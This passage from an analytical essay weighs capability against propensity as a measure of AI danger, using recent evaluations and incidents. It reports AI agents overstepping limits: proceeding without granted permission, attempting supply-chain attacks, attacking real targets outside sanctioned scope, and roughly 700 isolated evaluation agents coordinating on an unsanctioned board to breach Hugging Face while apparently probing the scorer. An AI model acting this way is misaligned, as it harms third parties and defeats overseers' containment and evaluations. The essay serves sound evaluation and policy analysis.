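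The more capable model did more simulated harm, as the proxy predicts. But the rate of completed attacks depends on both a model's tendency to attack and its skill. The results would have been roughly the same if both models had attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, with Astra succeeding almost every time and Sol about one time in five. Astra could also have made far more attempts. Capability would explain the whole difference in the first case, but little of it in the second. Counting attempts and successes separately would distinguish the two explanations.

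These results also put the two models in the opposite order from OpenAI's test with shortcuts, in which only Sol misbehaved. Astra also did better than Sol in a simulation described in OpenAI's system card, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. The security company Socket objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less flattering findings that outside evaluators had contributed to the system card. In some of the outside evaluators' tests, Astra asked for permission and then went ahead without receiving it.

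Both sets of results could be accurate. Astra may be better at following explicit prohibitions and worse at detecting or giving weight to boundaries that its instructions do not emphasize. If so, propensity, like intelligence, cannot be reduced to a single number, and a good score in one setting is weak evidence about behavior in another. This counts against using capability as a proxy for danger, since Astra's Critical rating would have been the same whatever these tests showed. It also gives the proxy's defenders a reason to be cautious about any claim that a very capable model is safe because it behaves well.

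The July attack on the AI company Hugging Face supports the critics more directly. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems during a cyber evaluation. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. No human user supplied a malicious aim. Astra took no part, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level, its highest threshold, so the harm came from systems below it.

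Capability mattered, because agents that could not write working attacks would have caused no breach, but so did the agents' number, their contact with one another and their access to the outside world. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the same models were much less dangerous in ordinary use than in the evaluation. The 700 agents' decisions were plainly not independent, which shows why one should be careful about multiplying a small attempt rate by the number of copies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's likely capability as reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring, alignment and containment.

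Access played a similar part in an earlier UK AISI evaluation. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them against real people and organisations, though it knew of no resulting harm. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 involved Sol. These counts can't be used to compare how prone the two models are to such behaviour, because they don't account for how many runs each model had.

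The institute had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named several systems as out of bounds. It had also given them live internet access, as a human attacker would have, and disabled the classifiers to measure underlying capability. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome unsurprising for those reasons. He is right that the arrangement made trouble more likely, but the agents still crossed a boundary their instructions had set, so access cannot be the whole explanation. Evaluators remove a model's usual restraints to learn the most it can do, and if the test environment has a way out, the test itself can give the model an opportunity to do harm. On 1 October the institute published an account of security changes to its evaluations and the work still to do.

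Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level only weeks before, so a Critical rating alone could not have separated the two models. OpenAI stopped the second release because of a finding about the model's propensity. Someone who favours capability thresholds can accept this and add that the finding was alarming only because of what the model could do. A weak model that exceeded its authorised scope would have been a nuisance, and OpenAI might well have released it with a warning.

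Outsiders have more trouble checking claims about propensity than claims about skill, which they can often test on a public model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They call the review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed during the company's review. METR expects different terms for future work.
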